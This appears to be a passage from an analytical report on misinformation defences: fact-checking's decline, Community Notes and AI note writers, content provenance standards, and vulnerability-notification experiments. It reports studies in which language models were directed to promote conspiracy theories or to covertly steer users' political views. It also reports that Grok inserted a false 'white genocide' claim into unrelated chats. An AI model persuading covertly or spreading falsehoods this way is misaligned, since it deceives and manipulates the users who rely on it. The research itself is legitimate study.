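The Duke Reporters' Lab began tracking fact-checking projects around the world in 2014. It counts about 180 active projects at the end of 2016 and a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Growth had been slowing before the peak. The largest net gain was 79 projects in 2019, and the total barely changed in 2023 and 2024.

In 2025 more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped and 10 started. The number of active projects fell to 441 by the end of that year and to 437 by 1 June 2026. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

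Duke Reporters' Lab keeps finding fact-checking projects that it had missed, so totals from different reports aren't directly comparable. Its *2025 census* (2025) put the total for the end of 2024 at 451, which the lab has since raised to 464. Subtracting the 2025 total from the old 2024 figure would give a loss of 10 projects, when the real loss was 23.

Even the corrected count, which has fallen by about 6% from its peak, probably understates the contraction, because a project that lays off half its staff still counts as one project. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 fact-checkers, nearly half reported that their revenue had fallen in 2025, and more than a third reported that they had cut staff.

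How far fact-checking can spread depends on how much money outsiders will provide, and that amount can fall. The standard diffusion S-curve can't describe this record because it assumes that adoption climbs towards a fixed ceiling and never declines. Readers get most of the benefit of fact-checking but rarely pay for it, so projects depend on platforms, grants and donations. In Poynter's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), 56.9% of organisations said a single source had provided at least half of their 2025 revenue.

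Meta had been one of the main sources of funding for fact-checkers, whom it paid to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram so that it could label the false ones. In early 2025 it ended the programme for all its American users and began to replace it with notes written by users. A company that can turn on a defence for every user at once, as mail providers did with spam filters, can also turn it off for all of them.

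### How Community Notes chooses a note

Meta modeled its replacement on Community Notes, which X launched as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers, called contributors, propose short notes with sources on posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

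X's algorithm does this by estimating how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint and how much from the note itself. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that best fit

*rating* ≈ *μ* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*

Here *μ* is the average rating on the platform, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *s* is the slant of the note, and *h* is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings alone, though in practice they closely match the political divide between left and right.

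Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 left-leaning raters (*v* = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*v* = +1) rate two notes. The raters are equally generous, so *g* is 0 for all of them, and *μ* is 0.25.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Slant *s* | Helpfulness *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 10% | 78% | −0.425 | 0.275 |
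| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a majority vote, but the algorithm attributes most of its support to the note's slant, and only note B passes the threshold. That threshold was 0.40 when Chuai and colleagues studied the system in 2023.

The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a good note isn't shown until enough people have rated it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective minimum at ten ratings. The researchers, who are on the team that runs Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, report that only 10.4% of human-written notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison become visible, and that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer than ten ratings.

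These rules reduce the risk of a wrong correction, much as caution in email authentication reduces the risk of losing mail. They seem to work fairly well. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The rules also delay corrections, because a note can't appear until people on both sides have seen it and agreed.

### The measured delay and its effect

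X made notes visible to all American users on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. Chuai and colleagues examined about 30,000 English-language tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. After the American launch, the average delay between a tweet and a visible note was 2.85 days, and after the worldwide launch it was 2.23 days. The fastest note in the data appeared after 80.2 minutes, by which time a typical tweet has had half its views.

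Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that the launch reduced engagement with misinformation in particular. After the launch, retweets of tweets with a visible note fell by 35.5% relative to misleading tweets whose notes stayed hidden. But in the same comparison, retweets of tweets that contributors had marked as accurate, which never carried a note, fell by 39.5%. Something else on the platform had probably reduced both.

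Slaughter and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a different method. Between March and June 2023 they followed 40,078 posts on which somebody had proposed a note, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. A note became visible on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a weighted mix of posts whose notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the post's growth up to the moment its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the later gap between the post and the mix.

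After a note appeared, a post got 46.1% fewer reposts than expected. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, because about three quarters of the reposts had come before the note. The table splits the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column is the third column divided by the second, which is the share of expected reposts still to come when the note appeared.

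| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Over the first two days, a delay in adding a note barely weakens its effect on the next person's decision to repost, but it leaves fewer potential reposters to see the note. Even the posts that got notes fastest had already received half of their reposts by then. These comparisons are between different posts, though, and posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways, such as being more obviously false.

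The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Chuai and colleagues asked whether the launch changed the total engagement of misleading tweets, while Slaughter and colleagues asked what happened to a post once its note appeared. The first method is also much less precise. Comparing misleading tweets with accurate ones around the American launch, Chuai and colleagues estimated about 17% fewer retweets, with a margin of error from about 41% fewer to 17% more. A true reduction of 11.6% falls within that range. A separate study by Chuai and colleagues, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, did find that reposts fell by about half after a note appeared.

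The average delay of more than two days also fits with the later study's median of about 23 hours, since a few very late notes raise an average more than a median. X has since shortened the process by running the algorithm faster and automatically copying a note to other posts that contain the same image or link. As with antivirus signatures, people have to recognise the first case, but a computer can match the rest.

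### Notes in place of fact-checkers

By the end of 2026, notes were replacing professional fact-checks in more places. In September, Meta began testing them in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company had suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warned that notes were not a sufficient replacement and could lead to real-world harm. It asked the company to keep both, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026).

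Meta bases its case for Community Notes on size, saying that more than 1.4 million American contributors have produced over 50,000 notes and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw one in July 2026. But Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is about one note for every 28 contributors after a year and a half, and suggests that contributors who never see their notes published may lose interest.

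The number of people who saw a note also doesn't show how many false posts went without one. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) compared Instagram's notes with the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, and found that notes covered only 3% of them. One site is a small sample, though, and users may have put notes on posts that the site never looked at.

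Notes and fact-checks also depend on each other. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that volunteers are faster than professionals but often build on professional fact-checks when a false claim is already well known. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore cut off some of the evidence its volunteers use.

### Notes drafted by AI

Language models might write notes that people don't have time to write. In June 2025 *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that models should write notes alongside people, while only people should rate them. X let the first AI writer into Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X added in February 2026. X's own model, Grok, drafts a note, and contributors improve it with ratings and suggestions.

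Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on the live platform. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough, and published 1,614 notes on posts that users had flagged. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage shrank among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right, and was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because there is less authoritative evidence to cite.

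Only 13.07% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The AI notes got a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, but the difference in how many would have become visible was too small to be conclusive.

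By June 2026, AI was writing a large share of the notes on X. Miller and colleagues report that a single program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that became visible. It was first on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. The number of notes becoming visible each day has risen by 86% since the first AI writer arrived.

The company's team describes the AI notes as an addition to the human ones and points out that 42% of the posts with a visible note have only AI notes. Some of those posts would otherwise have had no note, but volunteers may have left others alone because an AI note was already there, which would make the gain smaller than it looks.

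Faster writing shortens only the first part of the delay. Every note still needs ratings from people who disagree, and raters are scarce. X designed the system around this shortage. An AI writer may propose 50 notes a day if 10% of its notes succeed (after subtracting those that raters reject), and up to 500 if 20% do. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail. It produces 52% of visible notes with 22% of all ratings, so it needs fewer ratings per visible note than other writers do. If AI drafts keep multiplying, the number of willing raters will determine how quickly notes appear.

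### Whether a late correction is useless

On X, a note that arrives after two days does almost nothing to stop a post spreading. It may even draw attention to an old post, since views and replies rose slightly faster than expected after notes appeared on the posts that had waited longest for one. A late correction can still change what people believe.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the effect in people the model had misled.

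In an experiment, though, everyone who hears the falsehood also gets the correction. On X, going by figures from Slaughter and colleagues, about 59% of a post's views came before its note. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later gets a note. But on the posts in that study, those interactions came to less than 1% of views, so most earlier readers will probably see the note only if they come across the post again. A platform could make late corrections more useful by sending them to everyone who had seen the post. This would cost little, but the platform would have to tell its users repeatedly that it had shown them something false.

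### How large the threat is

AI could make false or one-sided claims cheaper to produce and more convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed a British policy question with either an AI or a human, and the researchers measured how far their agreement moved on a scale of 0 to 100. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, AI raised over three times as much for charity as canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the same cause.

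Most of the AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A fact-checker who spends hours on one claim cannot check claims at that rate.

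However, when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

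Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved 1 percentage point after eight weeks of covert persuasion and 21 points after the one open conversation. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically detectable but only about a tenth the size of the open one.

After five weeks, only a third of users had been in a chatbot conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from those users, the effect on them would be about a sixth of that of an open conversation. The comparison favours the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

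This supports writers who doubt that laboratory results carry over. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have had the tools. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning the ability to persuade into actual influence will be hard. But Velez and colleagues tested only one fairly obscure policy, and there are other ways to reach people than through an assistant that has to wait for an opening. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already hold two-way text conversations with voters.

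If AI persuasion grows, much of it will happen in private, where there is no public post for a volunteer to correct. The defence would then have to be built into the model. Costello and colleagues found that an instruction to give only accurate information made the models far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. A developer can apply such a rule to all its users at once, so the coverage lag could be very short. But the same control can also be used to spread false claims. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

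## Adoption records: content provenance standards

Fact-checkers and volunteer note writers start work after a false claim has begun to spread. Provenance standards add evidence to a photo or video when somebody makes it, so viewers can check where it came from before they believe it. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), defines Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and later edits. C2PA's members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

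According to Fortune (2025), technology and media companies founded the C2PA in February 2021. Image generators did not reach the general public until 2022, so this defence had a head start, unlike spam filters and antivirus software.

### How a Content Credential works

IPTC (2026) explains the system in a guide for newsrooms. When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the process runs roughly like this:

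1. The camera records some statements about the picture, such as which device took it, when, and whether AI played a part. The standard's term for these is assertions.
2. The camera computes a hash, a short code derived from the image. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
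4. It attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is.
5. Software that opens the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature and compares the certificate with the C2PA Trust List, which covers products that have passed a vetting programme.
6. A website or app displays the result. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on the image, and clicking it shows the tool and the owner of the certificate.

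If a forger alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Replacing the recorded hash invalidates the signature. The forger could sign the altered picture with a new key, but that key's certificate would not be on the trust list.

Honest editing also changes a file's hash. As Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains, photo editors routinely crop pictures, adjust the exposure and add captions without misrepresenting the scene. A system that accepted only untouched files would reject most news photographs. Compatible editing software therefore adds a signed record of its changes, so the file carries its edit history.

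The main signature identifies a product, not a person. A publisher that wants to attach its name to a picture adds another signature with its own certificate, which costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year. Most of the expense comes from adding signing to a newsroom's existing systems.

A picture with a valid credential can still be misleading. A photographer can stage the scene, and a newspaper can put a false caption under a genuine photo and sign both.

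### How uploads lose the record

A credential normally travels as metadata stored in the file alongside the picture. Platforms usually make their own copies of uploaded photos and often discard the metadata. LinkedIn reads credentials and displays the pin, but it strips them from the images it shows, so readers can't download a picture and check its credential independently.

Publishers also lose metadata. Their content management systems may produce several sizes of each picture, and every size needs its own signature. In October 2026 IPTC reported the launch of Metawatch, a monthly check of over 500 publishers in 122 countries for photographs stripped of their credits and captions.

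The C2PA deliberately made its metadata removable, because many programs have legitimate reasons to delete metadata and forcing them to keep it could break them or take control away from users. For metadata lost by accident, it proposes keeping a second copy of the record in an online database and using the picture itself to find it, through either a fingerprint (a code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly) or an invisible watermark.

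Google's SynthID is such a watermark. It changes the picture in ways that a detector can find but people can't see. Such watermarks can survive cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots, all of which destroy a credential's link to the file. But a watermark carries much less information than a credential. It can show that a particular company's tool made or edited an image, while a credential can list each edit and who signed for it. Watermark detection is also statistical, so it sometimes misses a mark or finds one that isn't there, whereas a signature check gives a definite answer.

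Watermarks are also hard to standardize. If a company publishes its method, anyone can work out how to remove the mark, but if it keeps the method secret, only its own detector can read the mark. Adobe published its TrustMark system, so it protects against accidental loss but not against a determined forger. Most companies keep their methods secret, so software has to query every registered watermarking system in turn to recover a lost credential.

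Google's Gemini uses both SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials on the images it generates, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same. Using both covers more cases, because a screenshot removes the credential but may leave the watermark.

### What a missing credential proves

At present, a missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. The picture may be a fake from a tool that adds no credential, a real photo from an ordinary phone, or a signed photo that lost its credential on upload.

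This would change if nearly all real photos carried credentials. IPTC hopes viewers will one day treat a missing credential as a warning. The invented example below shows how far adoption would have to go. Of its 1,000 images, 900 are real and 100 are AI fakes without credentials.

| Real photos with a credential | Real photos without one | Fakes without one | Share of images without a credential that are fake |
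|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

When 2% of real photos are signed, an unsigned image is about as likely to be fake as any other image. Even if 95% were signed, nearly a third of unsigned images would be real, and many of those would probably come from people with old phones or good reasons to hide their identity.

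A newspaper can use a credential to prove that its own photo is genuine even if nobody else signs anything, so credentials are useful long before they are widely adopted. But this works only if the reader's software displays them, and IPTC's guide says that browsers do not by default. Readers have to install an extension or visit a site such as LinkedIn.

### A defence that came before the threat

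The idea is older than the C2PA. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began building tools for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years earlier, at a time when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false. The two groups argued that every camera should have a "proof mode" and discussed the idea with Apple in about 2016.

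| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2011 | WITNESS and the Guardian Project start building tools for verifiable photos and video |
| 2014 | They call for a proof mode on every camera |
| 2019 | Adobe founds the Content Authenticity Initiative to promote provenance technology |
| February 2021 | Companies found the C2PA |
| 2022 | Image generators reach the general public |
| By October 2024 | A few Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras can sign photos or are due to get the feature |
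| 2025 | Google's Pixel 10 phones support the standard |
| September 2026 | Apple puts its own signing system on the iPhone 18 Pro |

Measured from 2022, the arrival lag was negative, since a published standard and working prototypes existed before the threat became common. The coverage lag is large and still growing. Anyone with a browser can now make a realistic fake, but signing a real photo requires one of a few camera or phone models. Notebookcheck's *Apple criticizes AI photos* (2024) lists the supported cameras as the Leica M11-P, the Nikon Z6 III and three Sony models, some of which still needed a software update. Canon has since added signing to two professional models for news organisations.

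Campaigners foresaw the problem, explained it to the largest companies and built a version of the solution a decade before most people needed it, so lack of foresight can't explain the delay. Gregory argues that they were too early. Companies had little reason to add a feature against a threat their customers had not yet faced, as Rogers's account of preventive innovations would predict.

France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts using C2PA, and a Japanese broadcaster told an IPTC meeting in October 2026 that it had used the standard in production for a year. Both can sign their own programmes without anyone else's agreement, but viewers on social media may never see the signatures.

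### Apple's separate system

Apple's Reference Image is the largest addition to this defence so far. In its design paper, Apple (2026) presents it as an alternative to C2PA and criticises that standard on several grounds. C2PA cameras sign a photo after their software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can alter the picture before it is signed. If any later step in the chain of edits is compromised, the viewer may not notice. The record may also link a photo to a device or a person, which could endanger photographers in dangerous places.

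When the owner selects Reference mode, Apple's camera sensor restarts in a state that prevents its software from changing the data, and signs the pixels itself immediately after capture. A secure processor in the phone signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting.

Signed timestamps from Apple also prove roughly when the owner took the photo. The phone collects one about every 15 minutes and another after each photo. If the last timestamp before the photo is from 14:00 and the next is from 14:09, Apple guarantees that the photo was taken between those times. The phone's own clock is weaker evidence, since the owner can change it.

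*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's account of how the signed data become a viewable picture. The phone uploads this "digital negative" to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that it cannot see the data they process. The servers turn the data into a picture, and Apple's signing service signs it. Nobody can tell from two such pictures whether the same phone took them. If somebody finds a way to cheat, Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from a given sensor.

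Viewers rely on one company in Apple's system, whereas in C2PA they rely on a list of vetted products from many companies. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to the anonymity guarantee's dependence on Apple's cloud. They also raised the possibility of photographing a fake displayed on a screen, which no signature can prevent because it would accurately certify what the sensor captured. Apple's design also excludes any public proof of who took a picture, so a newspaper that wants to vouch for one still has to add its own name.

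The two systems will probably have to exist side by side. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) mentions support for SynthID and opens Reference Image to other companies' apps, but doesn't mention C2PA. Earlier, in Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), a developer asked whether iOS 27 would tag AI edits with metadata or content credentials. Apple's engineers replied that it uses IPTC and Exif metadata, two older formats for describing photos. In the spring of 2026, LinkedIn was reading C2PA records but not the IPTC field that other companies use to declare AI content, so it might well miss AI edits tagged this way.

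Few people can use Reference Image yet. It works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, which cost at least $1,199. Apple did not offer it in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and in the European Union users could view reference images but not take them. Elsewhere, owners have to choose the mode before taking the photo.

### Where the labelling chain breaks

The same standard is also used to label AI-made images on social media. To measure how well this works, journalists at Indicator spent three weeks in the autumn of 2025 publishing 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no others.

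For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post confirmed that a clip from OpenAI's Sora carried a credential with the words "Created using Generative AI", then uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight stripped this marker. Only YouTube showed a notice, which called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, found improvement on every platform except Instagram. The table combines the audit's results with IPTC's analysis of which markers each platform could read. Toolmakers mark images with either a C2PA credential or a simpler IPTC field that records how the image was made.

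| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Markers it seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA credentials, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but not Google's more complex credentials |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's credentials, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | C2PA credentials, but not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The IPTC field, but not C2PA credentials |

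The two best platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, each seem to have scored 67% because they missed all the output from one of the three companies whose tools Indicator used. LinkedIn missed Meta's, which carried only the IPTC field, and Pinterest missed Google's. If Meta had added a credential that LinkedIn could read, LinkedIn might have labelled almost everything. IPTC recommends that all toolmakers add both markers.

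On the better platforms, provenance labeling most often fails because the tool writes one marker and the platform reads another. The companies that make the generators are partly responsible. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its AI site, although it sits on the C2PA's steering committee. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the standard. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added no credential.

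Even if only a third of the 105 images came from Meta's own generator, Instagram's 15 labels would mean that it missed more than half of those. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in the C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them internally without showing users anything.

Missing labels are easier to fix than you would expect from the poor totals. In October 2025, only one of eight platforms labelled the Post's Sora clip, and its notice was half hidden. By March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the audit.

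### Why promised labels did not appear

Platforms and toolmakers face the coordination problem from the theory of tipping points, since markers are of little use until platforms read them, and reading them is of little use until files carry them. The format mismatches look like a result of this problem, but Google owns both a generator and YouTube, and Meta owns both a generator and Instagram, so neither has to wait for another company before labeling its own output. In the first audit, both regularly failed to label it. TikTok showed that one company can do this alone by labeling what its in-app tool produced.

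Weak incentives explain these cases better. A label mostly helps viewers who might otherwise believe a hoax and people the hoax would hurt, while the platform pays for the engineering and gains little. IPTC argues that platforms gain too, because credentials give moderators reliable information and audiences a reason to trust the site. These benefits are real but distant. Some customers also see watermarks as a defect. OpenAI let users on its "pro" plan download some Sora videos without the visible watermark, and other websites quickly offered to remove it.

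Privacy is a more serious objection for people who take photographs. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a WITNESS report's hypothetical case of a documentary filmmaker. Her editing software asked for her name when she installed it, and by default attaches it to every file she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, meaning to stay anonymous, but her name is still attached to the file.

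Even records without names could reveal a person's movements if someone collected the times, places and device details from months of their published photos. Checking a credential may also create a record of who looked at what.

The standard addresses part of this problem by letting users remove sensitive details while keeping the rest of the record, although many tools don't yet support this well. IPTC recommends that newsrooms strip all earlier records before publication and sign the file themselves, so that readers can trust the newsroom without learning the source's name. Apple's signing service plays a similar role for photographers.

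Privacy concerns are a good reason for a filmmaker to turn credentials off. They explain much less about why platforms miss AI images, because a label on a generated image only has to identify the tool. WITNESS itself generally supports transparency rules for AI, and its executive director, Gregory, welcomed Apple's system while noting unanswered questions.

The remaining explanation is that platforms give the standards low priority. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn of IPTC said in March that platforms had the talent to implement the standard the next day and lacked only the will. A Google spokesperson told The Post that adoption would take time. The low priority probably results from weak incentives, but it implies that modest pressure could have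 a large effect, because little work remains. The improvement between the two audits is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that the bad publicity caused it.

### What the laws ask for

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The accompanying code of practice recommends both a watermark and signed metadata. Indicator expected labelling requirements to take effect in the EU and California in the summer of 2026. By August, Anthropic had started to watermark its models' text, which Masnick attributes to the EU rules.

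California has also regulated the platforms. A law signed in October 2025 requires large online platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information that could show whether AI generated or altered a piece of content. This addresses the weaker part of adoption, which is platforms reading and showing the markers. The main toolmakers were already adding billions of them, and forcing them to add more would do little unless platforms also displayed them. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the other places with labelling rules in force or on the way.

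Both of Indicator's labelling audits came before the summer of 2026, so they provide a baseline for judging these laws but no evidence of their effect. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, said of the March results that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. If he is right, Instagram's figure should rise sharply once the company faces penalties, but it should rise slowly if the main obstacle is technical.

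The WITNESS report warns that a regulator might require C2PA credentials without understanding how much personal information they can carry. Without any change to the standard, a government could also demand that journalists register their identity before their work can carry a valid credential. Masnick objects that AI labels on text treat a person who used AI to correct their English the same way as someone who used it to deceive.

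### Fakes that carry no marks

The most obvious objection to labelling is that dishonest people will use tools that add no marks. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free and switch off its marking code. If a tool does attach a credential to an image, a screenshot removes it. Perfect labelling by the platforms would therefore mostly catch people who were not trying to fool anyone. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who suffers even when viewers know the image is fake.

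Labels for honest users still have some value. Many misleading images probably begin as jokes, advertisements or experiments, and mislead only after strangers share them without the original caption. A label that stays with the image would help in those cases. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labels told people that content was fake.

Detectors are the main alternative for unmarked files. They look for statistical traces of AI generation, so they don't need the toolmaker's cooperation, and a platform could run one on every upload. The Post reported that they were unreliable and that platforms had not widely deployed them. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Two months earlier it had found that Pangram, which detects AI-written text, often failed when the AI wrote in rhyme.

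Even a fairly accurate detector would mislabel many real photos on a large platform. If a platform receives a million images a day, 20,000 of them AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of real photos would produce 18,000 correct labels and 9,800 false ones. More than a third of the labels would be wrong. Toolmakers also keep releasing new generators, and a detector may miss their images until its makers have collected examples, much as an antivirus company needs a copy of a virus before it can write a signature.

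Supporters of provenance answer the objection better when they argue that the standard's main purpose is to authenticate real images. Somebody with a fake gains by removing an AI label, but gains nothing by removing a camera's signature and can't easily forge one, while somebody with a real photo wants the signature to survive. WITNESS started from this problem because people were denying that genuine footage was real, and better generators make such denials more believable.

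Forgery remains possible, and Kaye and Dixon list it among the standard's technical hurdles in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025). But a forger has to defeat a particular camera's security, which is much harder than choosing a different image generator. IPTC also says the C2PA has fixed some weaknesses in early versions, for instance by requiring secure timestamps.

The reply has its own weakness, because a signature helps only photographers who have the right camera and viewers whose software displays the result. Professional photojournalists can buy that camera, and they already work for organisations that readers may trust. The people who most need proof are often bystanders who film something unexpected on whatever phone they have, and on an iPhone 18 Pro they would need to have chosen Reference mode before the event began. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image'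 Photo Authentication* (2026) suggests that the mode is aimed at professionals for this reason. A phone maker could instead sign every photo by default, which would cover bystanders, but it would then have to protect the privacy of everyone who never asked for a signature.

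## Experiments and rule changes that made defences spread faster

The adoption records contain many hints about causes but few clean tests, which change one condition for some people and not for others. Home firewalls, for example, spread after Microsoft began switching one on by default, but many homes were also getting internet boxes with a built-in firewall. Security researchers have run randomised tests of emails that warn owners about their vulnerable machines. Most of the evidence on software defaults, prices and legal orders compares adoption before and after a change, which is easier to misread.

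### Telling owners that they are exposed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption program that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including secret keys. Most operators patched within days, but progress stalled after two weeks with 2.4% of encrypted web servers still vulnerable.

Researchers who had been scanning the internet for the flaw ran an experiment on machines that were still vulnerable. They left out embedded devices, which made up more than half of the vulnerable machines, because the owners probably had no way to patch them. The other machines they studied, 212,805 in all, belonged to networks with 4,648 contact addresses, which the researchers split at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April listing its vulnerable machines and linking to repair instructions. Group B received the same email on 7 May.

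Within a day, 20.6% of group A had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of group B, which had not yet been emailed. After group B got its email, it caught up with group A at about 57%. This was a large gain from just an email, though the measure was lenient, since a contact with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as soon as it had patched one.

The researchers also surveyed contacts who had replied positively, and 17 answered. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and had started repairs before the email arrived. Some machines were still vulnerable because the respondents' own scans had missed them or because the respondents did not control them. Seventeen people who had replied positively are a poor sample, but their answers suggest that the useful part of the email was its list of vulnerable machines.

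Later trials dealt with less famous flaws and had weaker results. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) warned networks about industrial control equipment reachable by anyone on the internet, firewalls that left a machine's newer type of internet address unprotected, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Detailed emails sent straight to a network's listed contact worked best. After two weeks, these contacts had acted at 2.4 times the control group's rate on the firewalls and three times its rate on the industrial equipment, but no more than 18% of any group had fixed anything. The warnings about amplifiers had no measurable effect, perhaps because operators had already ignored several earlier campaigns.

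The firewall comparison has a weak control. The researchers had to warn everyone before they published the flaw, so they used the same networks' behaviour in the 25 days before the emails instead of an untreated group.

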